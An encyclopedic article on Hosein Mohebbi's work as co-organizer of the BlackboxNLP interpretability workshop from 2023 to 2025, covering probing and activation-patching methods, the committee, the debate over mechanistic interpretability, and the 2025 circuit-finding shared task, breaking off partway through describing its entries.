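# Hosein Mohebbi as co-organizer of the BlackboxNLP workshop, 2023–2025

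## The workshop and Mohebbi's place on its committee

Hosein Mohebbi is a researcher in interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent and compute, and why they produce their outputs. He served on the organizing committee of BlackboxNLP, the Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while he was a doctoral candidate at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The workshop is a yearly one-day meeting on the inner workings of neural networks used in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language. Mohebbi also co-edited the proceedings of all three editions and has published papers at the workshop since 2021.

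### Looking inside a language model

Researchers call neural networks black boxes because even someone who can see every number in a network cannot tell from those numbers alone why it produced one word rather than another. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) wrote in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but typically harder to understand.

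Most of the models the workshop now deals with are Transformers, a design from 2017. A Transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). One Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. The vector that a part of the network produces for a given input is called an activation. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions, so the new vector for "it" can draw heavily on the vector for "dog" earlier in the sentence. Each layer does this several times in parallel with separate weights, and each parallel unit is called an attention head. In a model that writes text, a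 final step converts the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

To find out whether such a vector carries the information that a noun is plural, researchers usually start with probing. They train a small classifier to predict the property from the vector alone. If it succeeds, the information is probably there. Giulianelli and colleagues, who won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, used such classifiers to trace when and where a language model kept track of subject-verb agreement. But a classifier can succeed even if the network hasn't learned the property. Alishahi and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Bowman, presented at the same workshop, in which classifiers recovered parts of speech quite accurately from a network with random, untrained weights. The random states still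 preserved the identity of nearby words, so the classifier could learn to predict parts of speech from them.

Even a sound probe leaves open whether the model makes any use of what the probe finds. Activation patching is a way to test that. It needs two similar prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) divides the procedure into three runs:

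1. In the clean run, the researcher enters the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher enters the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher enters the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one activation, for instance the output of a single attention head, with its stored counterpart from the clean run.

If "Paris" becomes more probable, the overwritten activation carries information that distinguishes the two cases, and the rest of the model uses it. In one demonstration, Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and the answer changed from Rome to Paris. A single result like this covers only one pair of prompts, so researchers normally repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs.

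### Purpose, history and formats

BlackboxNLP first met in October 2018 at EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), one of the field's main conferences. Its organizers were Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University and Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University. They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up. The workshop has met every year since, at EMNLP except in 2019, when it met at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its aim has hardly changed. In the *Last Call for Papers* (2024), the organizers still wanted to bring together people who use ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience to interpret language models.

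The subject matter has changed more. Many of the 2018 papers dealt with recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. Alishahi and colleagues singled out just two submissions on the inner workings of the Transformer, which was then new. By 2023 the organizers' list of topics included mechanistic interpretability, which in its narrow technical sense means explaining a network through the causal mechanisms of its internal parts. The day ended with a panel on the subject.

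The founders also saw no agreement on how to evaluate the methods that people were presenting. Some authors had only checked whether their results looked plausible, but an explanation can seem reasonable to a person without reflecting how the model made its decision. Alishahi and colleagues therefore asked for common benchmarks and shared tasks. A shared task, such as the one the 2025 committee ran, is an open competition in which teams run their methods on the same data and are scored the same way.

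The workshop accepts archival papers and extended abstracts. Archival papers report finished, unpublished research in up to eight pages plus references. They go through double-blind review and appear in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive. Extended abstracts run to two pages, may describe work in progress or a paper already published elsewhere, and do not appear in the proceedings. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2025 kept both formats, and authors could also submit a paper with its existing reviews from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that the field's conferences share. The organizers also give poster space to papers from the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume for papers that passed the conference's review but did not get a place in its main programme.

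The proceedings therefore hold only part of what people present at the workshop. The organizers reported 66 submissions in the preface to BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023), and accepted 29 full papers and 17 extended abstracts. Another 19 Findings papers brought the programme to 65 pieces of work, fewer than half of which are in the volume. The preface to BlackboxNLP (2025) gives 99 submissions, 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three shared-task papers. Submissions grew by half in two years while the number of full papers barely changed, and nearly all the growth in accepted work was in abstracts. The share of submissions accepted fell from about 70 to about 58 per cent.

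The printed edition of the 2024 proceedings, BlackboxNLP (2024), contains 35 papers. The Anthology's page for the workshop, *BlackboxNLP*, lists 30 items for 2023, 36 for 2024 and 33 for 2025, including the front matter in each year. The largest volume from 2019 to 2025 was the 2021 one, with 44 items.

### The committee, 2023 to 2025

Ten people served on the committee over the three editions. The affiliations below come from each year's proceedings or call for papers.

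| Organizer | 2023 (Singapore) | 2024 (Miami) | 2025 (Suzhou) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov | Technion | Technion | Technion |
| Najoung Kim | Boston University, Google | Boston University | Boston University |
| Hosein Mohebbi | Tilburg University | Tilburg University | Tilburg University |
| Jaap Jumelet | University of Amsterdam | University of Amsterdam | – |
| Sophie Hao | New York University | – | – |
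| Arya McCarthy | Johns Hopkins University | – | – |
| Aaron Mueller | – | Northeastern University, Technion | Boston University |
| Hanjie Chen | – | Rice University | Rice University |
| Dana Arad | – | – | Technion |
| Gabriele Sarti | – | – | University of Groningen |

Only Belinkov, Kim and Mohebbi served on the committee in all three years. Belinkov had already co-organized the workshop in 2019, 2020 and 2021, according to the BlackboxNLP (2023) website. Mohebbi and Jumelet were the doctoral candidates on the 2023 committee. In 2025, three of the seven organizers were doctoral candidates (Mohebbi, Sarti and Arad), according to the BlackboxNLP (2025) website.

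The organizers of each edition also edited its proceedings, so Mohebbi's name is on all three volumes, including BlackboxNLP (2024). He signed the 2023 preface with the five other organizers. He also reviewed that year, and Jumelet is the only other organizer on the list of reviewers. The 2025 list includes none of the organizers. Mohebbi himself sent the last call for papers in 2024, posting it on 8 August to Corpora, a mailing list for people who work with language data.

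Documents like these are good evidence of membership, editorship and authorship, but poor evidence of who did what inside the committee, such as who chose the invited speakers, who handled which reviews or who first proposed the shared task. The 2025 list of topics, for example, includes the measurement of context mixing, meaning how much each word's internal representation draws on the other words around it. The 2023 list had no such item, and Mohebbi published two papers on context mixing as first author in 2023. He may well have suggested the addition, but the committee issued the list jointly, and the only evidence that he did is the match between the topic and his research.

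### From author to organizer

Mohebbi was an author at the workshop before he became an organizer. He took his master's degree at Iran University of Science and Technology from 2019 to 2021, under Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, with a thesis on linguistic knowledge in pre-trained language models. In 2021 he was the fourth of five authors on a BlackboxNLP paper. His CV lists its two lead authors, Mohsen Fayyaz and Ehsan Aghazadeh, as bachelor's students he supervised.

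Researchers had probed BERT, a widely used Transformer from Google, and tended to assume that related models would look the same inside. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) compared BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA, two related models that are trained differently. BERT is trained to predict masked words, XLNet to predict words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA to detect words that another network has replaced. The study used the base size of all three, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads and vectors of 768 numbers.

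Fayyaz and colleagues' first finding concerned a common method for locating knowledge. Researchers gave the probe a weighted blend of all layers, let it learn the weights, and treated the most heavily weighted layer as the location of the knowledge. Fayyaz and colleagues found that XLNet's input vectors are far shorter than those in its later layers. A probe has to put a large weight on short vectors to bring them up to the size of the rest, whatever they contain. They therefore argued that an earlier study might have been wrong to conclude from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input layer for coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing).

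They probed each layer separately instead, with a score from information theory that Voita and Titov had proposed in 2020. Imagine sending someone the correct labels for *N* examples, each label being one of *K* kinds, when the receiver already has the model's vectors. Without help from the vectors, the message takes *N* · log₂ *K* bits. If a classifier can predict the labels from the vectors, the message gets shorter, though the cost of learning the classifier counts towards its length. The length of this shorter message is the minimum description length, MDL, and the score is the ratio

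compression = (*N* · log₂ *K*) / MDL.

A thousand yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to encode. If 250 are enough with the vectors, the compression is 4; a value of 1 means the vectors did not help. In practice, Fayyaz and colleagues trained the classifier on increasingly large portions of the data and added up its errors, so a layer scores well only if the classifier learns quickly from it. This partly addresses the worry that a probe learns the task by itself.

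ELECTRA scored highest on all five linguistic tasks, though by very different margins. For coreference, its best layer reached a compression of 5.88, against 4.58 for BERT and 3.97 for XLNet. For recognizing names of people, places and events, ELECTRA reached 16.88 and BERT 16.87. On average, the linguistic information lay in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suspected that the training objective caused this difference, because BERT and XLNet have to turn their last vectors back into particular words, whereas ELECTRA needs information about context up to its last layer. They offered this as a hypothesis, and a comparison of three models that differ in several respects cannot settle it. The warning against generalizing from BERT does not depend on this explanation. Because the paper was a probing study, it could not show whether the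 models use the information that the probes extracted.

Mohebbi's next work was closer to that question. In November 2021 he began a doctorate at Tilburg under Alishahi and Chrupała, two of the workshop's three founders, and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam. He belonged to InDeep, a Dutch research consortium, whose *PhD Students* page describes his aim as developing methods that faithfully trace the flow of information within language models. His papers in the Anthology, listed under *Hosein Mohebbi*, include one on a new measure of context mixing, published in early 2023, and a study of speech models that won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP that December. The first workshop he helped organize was held at the same conference. He wrote again for BlackboxNLP in 2024, and in 2025 he co-wrote the report on the shared task with seven others.

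Mohebbi was connected to other organizers through the same circle. He co-authored a 2024 paper on encoder-decoder Transformers with Jumelet and Sarti, and taught a tutorial on interpretability with Jumelet the same year. Sarti was also in InDeep, and Chrupała was one of his supervisors. Such connections may have brought people onto the committee, but the only evidence for this is the connections themselves.

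Mohebbi stayed on as one of eight organizers for the 2026 edition in Budapest. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) lists him as an AI researcher at the company Whispp and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, but the BlackboxNLP website (2026) still lists him as a doctoral candidate at Tilburg.

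## The debate over mechanistic interpretability, 2023–2024

By the time Mohebbi joined the committee, a second group of researchers, who had little contact with the BlackboxNLP community, was also studying the inner workings of language models. They called their work mechanistic interpretability. Many of them came from AI safety, and they shared results on blogs and forums more often than at language-technology conferences. The 2023 committee devoted much of the workshop's programme to the subject. The 2024 proceedings included a paper on what "mechanistic" meant and how the two groups had become separate.

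### The 2023 programme

Both invited speakers in Singapore on 7 December 2023 talked about causes inside models. Zhijing Jin, a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich, spoke in the morning on "causal NLP". In the abstract on the BlackboxNLP website, Jin wrote that early studies had found correlations between a model's vectors and linguistic properties, and that causal analysis could add to this work in two ways. Researchers who study behaviour could compare the causes of a model's decision with those of a human's. Researchers who study a model's inner workings could intervene on its parts, or use causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given part.

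Antoine Bosselut, an assistant professor at EPFL in Lausanne, argued that the best methods for interpreting the knowledge in a model's parameters gave little guidance on how to change those parameters usefully. Bosselut's talk presented a method for finding small subnetworks that a model needs to express particular pieces of knowledge. It also introduced RECKONING, an algorithm that encodes new facts in a model while it is in use, so that the model can reason from them.

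After the awards, the organizers held an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe it in *Mechanistic?* as an attempt to bridge the gap between the communities. The workshop invited mechanistic researchers to take part, and the panel discussed the divide. They cite the video recording under the names of all six organizers, including Mohebbi. The citation credits him as a host of the panel but does not show that he spoke. They report only one person's view from the recording, that of Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, who conceded that his community's growing interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to the specialized NLP venues.

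### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe presented their paper at the 2024 workshop in Miami. They found that researchers used "mechanistic interpretability" in four senses:

1. Narrow technical: research that explains a neural network through its causal mechanisms.
2. Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
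3. Narrow cultural: any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. Broad cultural: any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables in a causal model, the causes, into others, the effects. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the narrow technical sense with induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. Suppose a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some attention heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token after it, which is "B". This explains part of how the model gets from input to output in terms of what its components do. Testing a model only on inputs and outputs would not count, because it does not examine the components. A probe alone would not count either, because it is not a causal test.

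Some researchers want a still stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet this definition without further explanation of how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting the next one. Most early work in mechanistic interpretability would not meet it either, and the stricter definition has not been widely adopted.

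The definitions classify some papers differently. Activation patching is causal and concerns a model's internals, so it is mechanistic in both technical senses. Vig and colleagues, including Yonatan Belinkov, were one of the first two groups to apply it to neural networks, in 2020, but they came from the NLP side, so their paper is not mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense. The 2021 probing study by Fayyaz, Mohebbi and others meets only the two broad definitions. A purely behavioural test by a member of the mechanistic community would meet the narrow cultural definition, even though it would not examine the model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe applied that definition by classing papers according to whether the lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic and AI alignment communities or had close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. Jacob Andreas, in a 2024 post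 they cite, suspected that the distinction was mainly about the authors' social network.

### How two communities came to study the same models

NLP researchers were publishing focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability a track at its main conference. In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began a series of articles analysing circuits in models that process images. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's output. Most interpretability work in computer vision then used saliency maps, but researchers were increasingly sceptical of them.

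The idea was new in computer vision. But in 2021, after researchers involved in the series had moved to Anthropic, it turned to language models, where NLP researchers had been pursuing similar goals for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion a historical accident. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, advised against publishing because they feared it would advance dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know the other community was growing. The mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' silence on the forums for a lack of interest.

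When mechanistic papers began to appear at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the authors were rediscovering old results. Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work on its topic. Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Such posts are good evidence that researchers were irritated, but not of who found the results first.

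Some methods used in mechanistic interpretability had precedents in earlier work. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in GPT models, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had used the technique in 2020. Sparse autoencoders became a central interest of mechanistic researchers in 2023, but NLP researchers had worked on sparse encodings since at least 2018. These auxiliary networks rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Old objections to probes also apply to sparse autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that researchers must test the features by intervention before they can say that the model uses them.

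Both authors wrote from an NLP perspective and were listed as reviewers in the 2023 BlackboxNLP proceedings. But they discussed the paper with Nanda and Olah, whom they thank in it, and they give the newcomers considerable credit. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour. The work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. Mechanistic researchers also used causal tests more often to support their claims about attention patterns.

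The newcomers also had partly different motives. Many had come from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. The MATS training programme became a major way into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the field's new popularity to the newcomers, and suggest that many NLP researchers adopted the label because students and funders were looking for it.

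They also warned that some of this support could disappear if the alignment community lost confidence in the approach. That has happened only in part. Nanda later described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team had stayed in interpretability but dropped its ambitious reverse-engineering goals for more practical work on the safety of current models.

ACL's anonymity rules were one obstacle. Under the old rules, ACL did not treat a submission as anonymous if the authors posted or updated a preprint under their own names during a period that began a month before the deadline. According to ACL Rolling Review, the ban lasted as long as the paper was under review. This made it harder for people used to posting results immediately to submit, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that it discouraged mechanistic researchers. ACL abolished the period starting with the deadline of 15 February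 2024. Submissions still had to be anonymous, but authors could post and discuss their work elsewhere at any time.

The policy does less to explain why mechanistic researchers stayed away from BlackboxNLP itself. In 2023, while the old rule was in force at ACL's conferences, BlackboxNLP accepted papers that had already appeared as preprints, regardless of when they had been posted. Some researchers may not have known that, or may have ruled out all ACL venues.

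### Who came to BlackboxNLP

In the slides for their workshop talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the mechanistic community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. The proceedings show that several of them at least published there.

In 2023 Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg had a paper at BlackboxNLP on linear representations in a model's internal picture of the world. The programme in the proceedings lists it as one of eight talks, in the opening session. The workshop also had extended abstracts on circuits, including one on backtracking circuits in models trained to search trees. NLP researchers were doing closely related work too. Willem Zuidema, one of Mohebbi's supervisors, and Michael Hanna co-authored another of the eight talks, on identifying the components responsible for gender bias in an English language model.

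The 2024 volume contains more. Nanda or Arthur Conmy, a frequent co-author, appears on four of the 35 papers in the BlackboxNLP proceedings:

- *Gemma Scope* released a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters and selected layers of the 27-billion version. Training such a set costs too much for most researchers outside industry.
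- *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* traced positive and negative sentiment to a single direction in activation space. When the researchers removed this direction at every token, a model's accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent, which suggests that the model gathers up the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks.
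- *Copy Suppression* examined one attention head in GPT-2 Small. If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head lowers that word's probability. This behaviour accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's impact.
- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* presented a fast approximation to activation patching for finding circuits.

These papers make it hard to argue that mechanistic researchers stayed away from NLP venues altogether, as the written version of *Mechanistic?* comes close to suggesting. They don't refute the claim about attendance, because a paper with ten authors needs only one presenter, and a few closely connected people account for most of the examples. The proceedings also omit extended abstracts, so they miss some participants, and they list co-authors who didn't attend. Even a full list of participants wouldn't show what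 share of the mechanistic community came. Saphra and Wiegreffe asked their audience to raise a hand for the community they identified with, and a count would have been better evidence, but the slides don't include one.

Mechanistic researchers also had another venue in July 2024, when ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted the *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda was one of its six organizers. Another, Mor Geva, had co-authored an abstract at BlackboxNLP the year before, so the communities overlapped. But the new workshop gave mechanistic researchers less reason to choose an ACL venue.

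### Context mixing and circuits in Mohebbi's own work

The committee's position on the debate has to be inferred from what it did collectively. It listed mechanistic interpretability among the topics for 2023, chose the talks and held the panel. Belinkov went further and posted a public call for mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL venues, but he did so under his own name. A tutorial and a paper from 2024 are better sources for Mohebbi's views, though he wrote both with others. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite his 2023 work as an example of the NLP community's interest in linguistics as a tool of analysis. By 2024 he was teaching and using methods from both the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities.

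On 21 March 2024, Mohebbi taught a three-hour tutorial in Malta with Jaap Jumelet, Hanna, Afra Alishahi and Zuidema. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) argued that general-purpose methods such as probing and feature attribution often disagree with one another and become unreliable in new domains. It recommended methods that use the Transformer's particular structure. This was a change of emphasis for Mohebbi, whose 2021 workshop paper had relied on probing.

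The tutorial divided Transformer-specific methods into context mixing and mechanistic interpretability, with a half-hour lecture and a half-hour practical session on each. Mohebbi and colleagues included Anthropic's reports, Nanda's blog posts and the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues in their reading list. They also listed *Copy Suppression* and the attribution-patching paper, eight months before both appeared in the BlackboxNLP proceedings. The list is the kind of shared bibliography that Saphra and Wiegreffe found missing from popular guides to mechanistic interpretability, although the tutorial does not address the dispute over credit.

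Attention weights look like a ready-made measure of context mixing, because they determine how strongly one position draws on another. But large weights often fall on punctuation and separator tokens that carry little meaning, and attention is only one part of a layer. Mohebbi, Zuidema, Grzegorz Chrupała and Alishahi therefore proposed a measure called Value Zeroing in 2023. In a Transformer, every token has a value vector, which holds the content that other positions receive when they attend to it. To measure how much token *j* contributes to the representation of token *i*, the researcher sets *j*'s value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights alone and runs the layer again. The score is the cosine distance between the normal output *x*ᵢ and the altered output *x*ᵢ′:

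score = 1 − cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′).

If the vector for "it" hardly changes when "dog" is set to zero, "dog" contributed little. The scores for a text are then scaled to add up to 1, so raw scores of 0.1 and 0.3 for two context tokens become 0.25 and 0.75.

The same four researchers applied the approach to speech. In French, *livre* and *livres* ("book" and "books") sound the same, so a speech recognizer must infer the spelling from nearby words such as determiners. According to the abstract listed under *Hosein Mohebbi*, models with only an encoder, the part that builds representations of the input, used these cues. In models that also have a decoder, which produces the text, the decoder did most of this work instead of the encoder.

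A context-mixing score shows what goes into a representation, but the model may not use all of it to choose a word. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, presented at the Miami workshop, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) addressed this by combining Value Zeroing with a form of activation patching. They used short Wikipedia biographies, which tend to indicate a person's gender repeatedly. One begins "Ron Masak is an American actor. He began as a stage performer" and later mentions "his work". Before the model reaches "his", it has seen four cues: the first name, the last name, "actor" and "He". Earlier studies had mostly used sentences with a single cue, so they could not show which cue a model relies on when any of several would be enough.

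The test set had 1,435 texts, 287 for each number of cues from two to six. The researchers compared BERT, which processes the words on both sides of a hidden pronoun, with GPT-2, which processes only the words before it. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning it to predict male or female pronouns. Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 86.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-2's from 66.7 to 77.9 per cent. The analysis used only texts in which the model predicted the right pronoun, so it does not explain the errors.

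For the patching, Amirzadeh and colleagues made a second version of each text with every cue switched to the other gender, so that Ron Masak the actor, for example, became Amy Willinsky the actress. They then patched value vectors from the switched text into a run on the original, one token and one layer at a time. The score was the drop in the probability of the correct pronoun. If "his" fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the patched token would score 0.3. As in Value Zeroing, they left the attention weights unchanged, which let them separate the content of a cue from the pattern of attention around it.

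The two methods largely agreed. BERT relied more on the first cue, both in representing the missing pronoun and in predicting it. GPT-2 relied more on the last. In the Value Zeroing scores, BERT's reliance on the first cue appeared from the middle layers onwards, GPT-2's reliance on the last cue was greatest near the final layer, and fine-tuning strengthened both. Raw attention weights showed no clear pattern, which supports the tutorial's warning against relying on them.

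The exception was texts with only two cues, where patching the first cue affected GPT-2 more than patching the second. Those cues were a first name and a last name, and last names usually don't indicate gender, which would explain the exception. But BERT may also have preferred the first cue only because it was a first name. To check, the researchers removed the last names, replaced the first names with "he" or "she", and repeated the Value Zeroing analysis. The preferences stayed the same, so position explains them better than the type of word does, at least for how the models build their representations.

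There is less evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that encoder models favour early cues and decoder models late ones. That conclusion rests on one base-size model of each kind and a single grammatical task. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in training objective, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Mohebbi had warned in a 2021 paper against treating BERT as representative of related models, a caution that also applies here.

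## The 2025 shared task: finding circuits

In 2025 the committee ran the kind of competition that the workshop's founders had asked for after the first edition. Researchers had proposed many methods for finding circuits but tended to test them in their own ways, so it was hard to tell which worked best. In the call for submissions, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the organizers added that earlier evaluations had often confused how well a circuit performs a task with how closely it reproduces what the full model does.

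Mohebbi co-wrote the results paper, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Its authors appear in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate how much of the work he did.

### The benchmark and the rules

The organizers took the tasks, data and scoring from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. Aaron Mueller was also on the workshop committee. The circuit track uses four tasks, one of which has an easy and a challenge version:

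| Task | What the model has to do | Training examples | Private test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary" | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 34,400 (addition), 17,400 (subtraction) | 1,000 each |
| Multiple choice | Pick the colour of an object when the prompt has already given it | 110 | 50 |
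| ARC | Answer school science questions with four options | 2,251 (easy), 1,119 (challenge) | 1,188 (easy), 586 (challenge) |

The four models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB includes a model on a task only if it answers at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly, since there is little point in looking for the circuit behind a skill the model lacks. For example, GPT-2 Small picked the right option in only 30 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, so it appears only in the indirect-object task. This leaves eleven combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

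Entrants could freely use the training, validation and public test data. For the official result, they uploaded their circuits, which the organizers scored on a private test set. In the indirect-object task, the private sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public ones.

The organizers issued the call on 14 May 2025 and set 1 August as the deadline for results. To qualify for the final ranking, a team had to cover the three combinations of model and task that needed the least compute: GPT-2 and Qwen on indirect object identification, and Qwen on multiple choice. The organizers announced that they and MIB's creators would judge the entries on novelty as well as effectiveness.

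### Scoring a circuit

MIB treats a model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and the feed-forward blocks that follow them in each layer. A connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. For the sentence about Mary and John, the procedure has four steps:

1. The entrant gives every edge a score for how much it contributes to the answer "Mary".
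2. The entrant keeps only the highest-scoring edges, at nine sizes: at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of all edges.
3. The evaluation code runs the model on the sentence but patches every edge outside the circuit with its activation from a counterfactual sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". That sentence gives the model no reason to prefer Mary to John.
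4. The code measures how strongly the model still prefers "Mary" to "John".

The measure of preference, *m*, is the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. A circuit's faithfulness is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *C* is the circuit, *N* the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, in which the code has patched everything. Suppose, as an invented case, that the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 points and the empty circuit by 0. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 3 points then has a faithfulness of 0.75. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the preference, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

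Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some components make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 Small, for example, has attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. If a circuit leaves them out, the patched model can give "Mary" a higher score than the full model does.

Plotting *f* against circuit size gives a curve, from which MIB derives two scores. The circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance, CMD, is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, and lower is better:

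CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*,

where *k* is the share of edges in the circuit. An invented example shows why both are necessary. Take two circuits of equal weight, one with *f* = 1.5 and one with *f* = 0.5. Their average is 1.0, so the CPR suggests a perfect match. But each circuit lies 0.5 away from the full model, and the CMD is 0.5.

The same arithmetic means that a set of circuits with a CPR of 2.4 must have a CMD of at least 1.4. Several methods in the competition still score above 2 on CPR and close to 0 on CMD, because the two scores usually come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues rank edges by their signed scores, which favours edges that help the answer. For CMD, they rank edges by their absolute scores, so edges with a strong harmful effect are also included. According to Arad and colleagues, CPR may be more useful for finding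 the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including its mistakes.

Neither score puts much weight on small circuits. The code measures *f* at the nine sizes, adds the full model as a tenth point and joins the points with straight lines. Half of the horizontal axis lies between the 50 per cent circuit and the full model, so the 50 per cent circuit alone carries 40 per cent of the total weight, while the six circuits with 5 per cent of the edges or fewer together carry about 7 per cent. A method that recovers nothing at any of the nine sizes still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is what random circuits score on GPT-2. A method can therefore score well without finding a circuit small enough to study, which is what researchers usually want.

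### The existing methods

The most direct way to score an edge is edge activation patching, which patches that edge alone and records the change in *m*. This takes a separate run of the model for every edge, so Mueller and colleagues could not apply it to the two larger models.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast method from the 2024 workshop, estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the slope of *m* at that point. If an activation differs by 2 between the two sentences and *m* rises by 0.3 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate is poor when the slope changes between the two activation values, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several intermediate points, five in MIB's tests. EAP-IG-inputs takes these points between the two sentences' input vectors, while EAP-IG-activations takes them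 separately at each layer.

EAP-IG-inputs scored best overall among MIB's baselines. Exact patching did very well on GPT-2 but worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that the effect of patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching thousands together.

### The three entries

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, reasoning that each has different biases. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and its two refinements. The sequential ensemble starts with the EAP-IG-inputs scores and improves them by edge pruning, a slower method that learns a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. An edge carries its normal activation at 1, the counterfactual activation at 0, and a mixture in between. The numbers are trained to switch off as many edges as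 possible while preserving the model's behaviour. They have no sign, so the team took the sign either from the original scores or from a further gradient calculation. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

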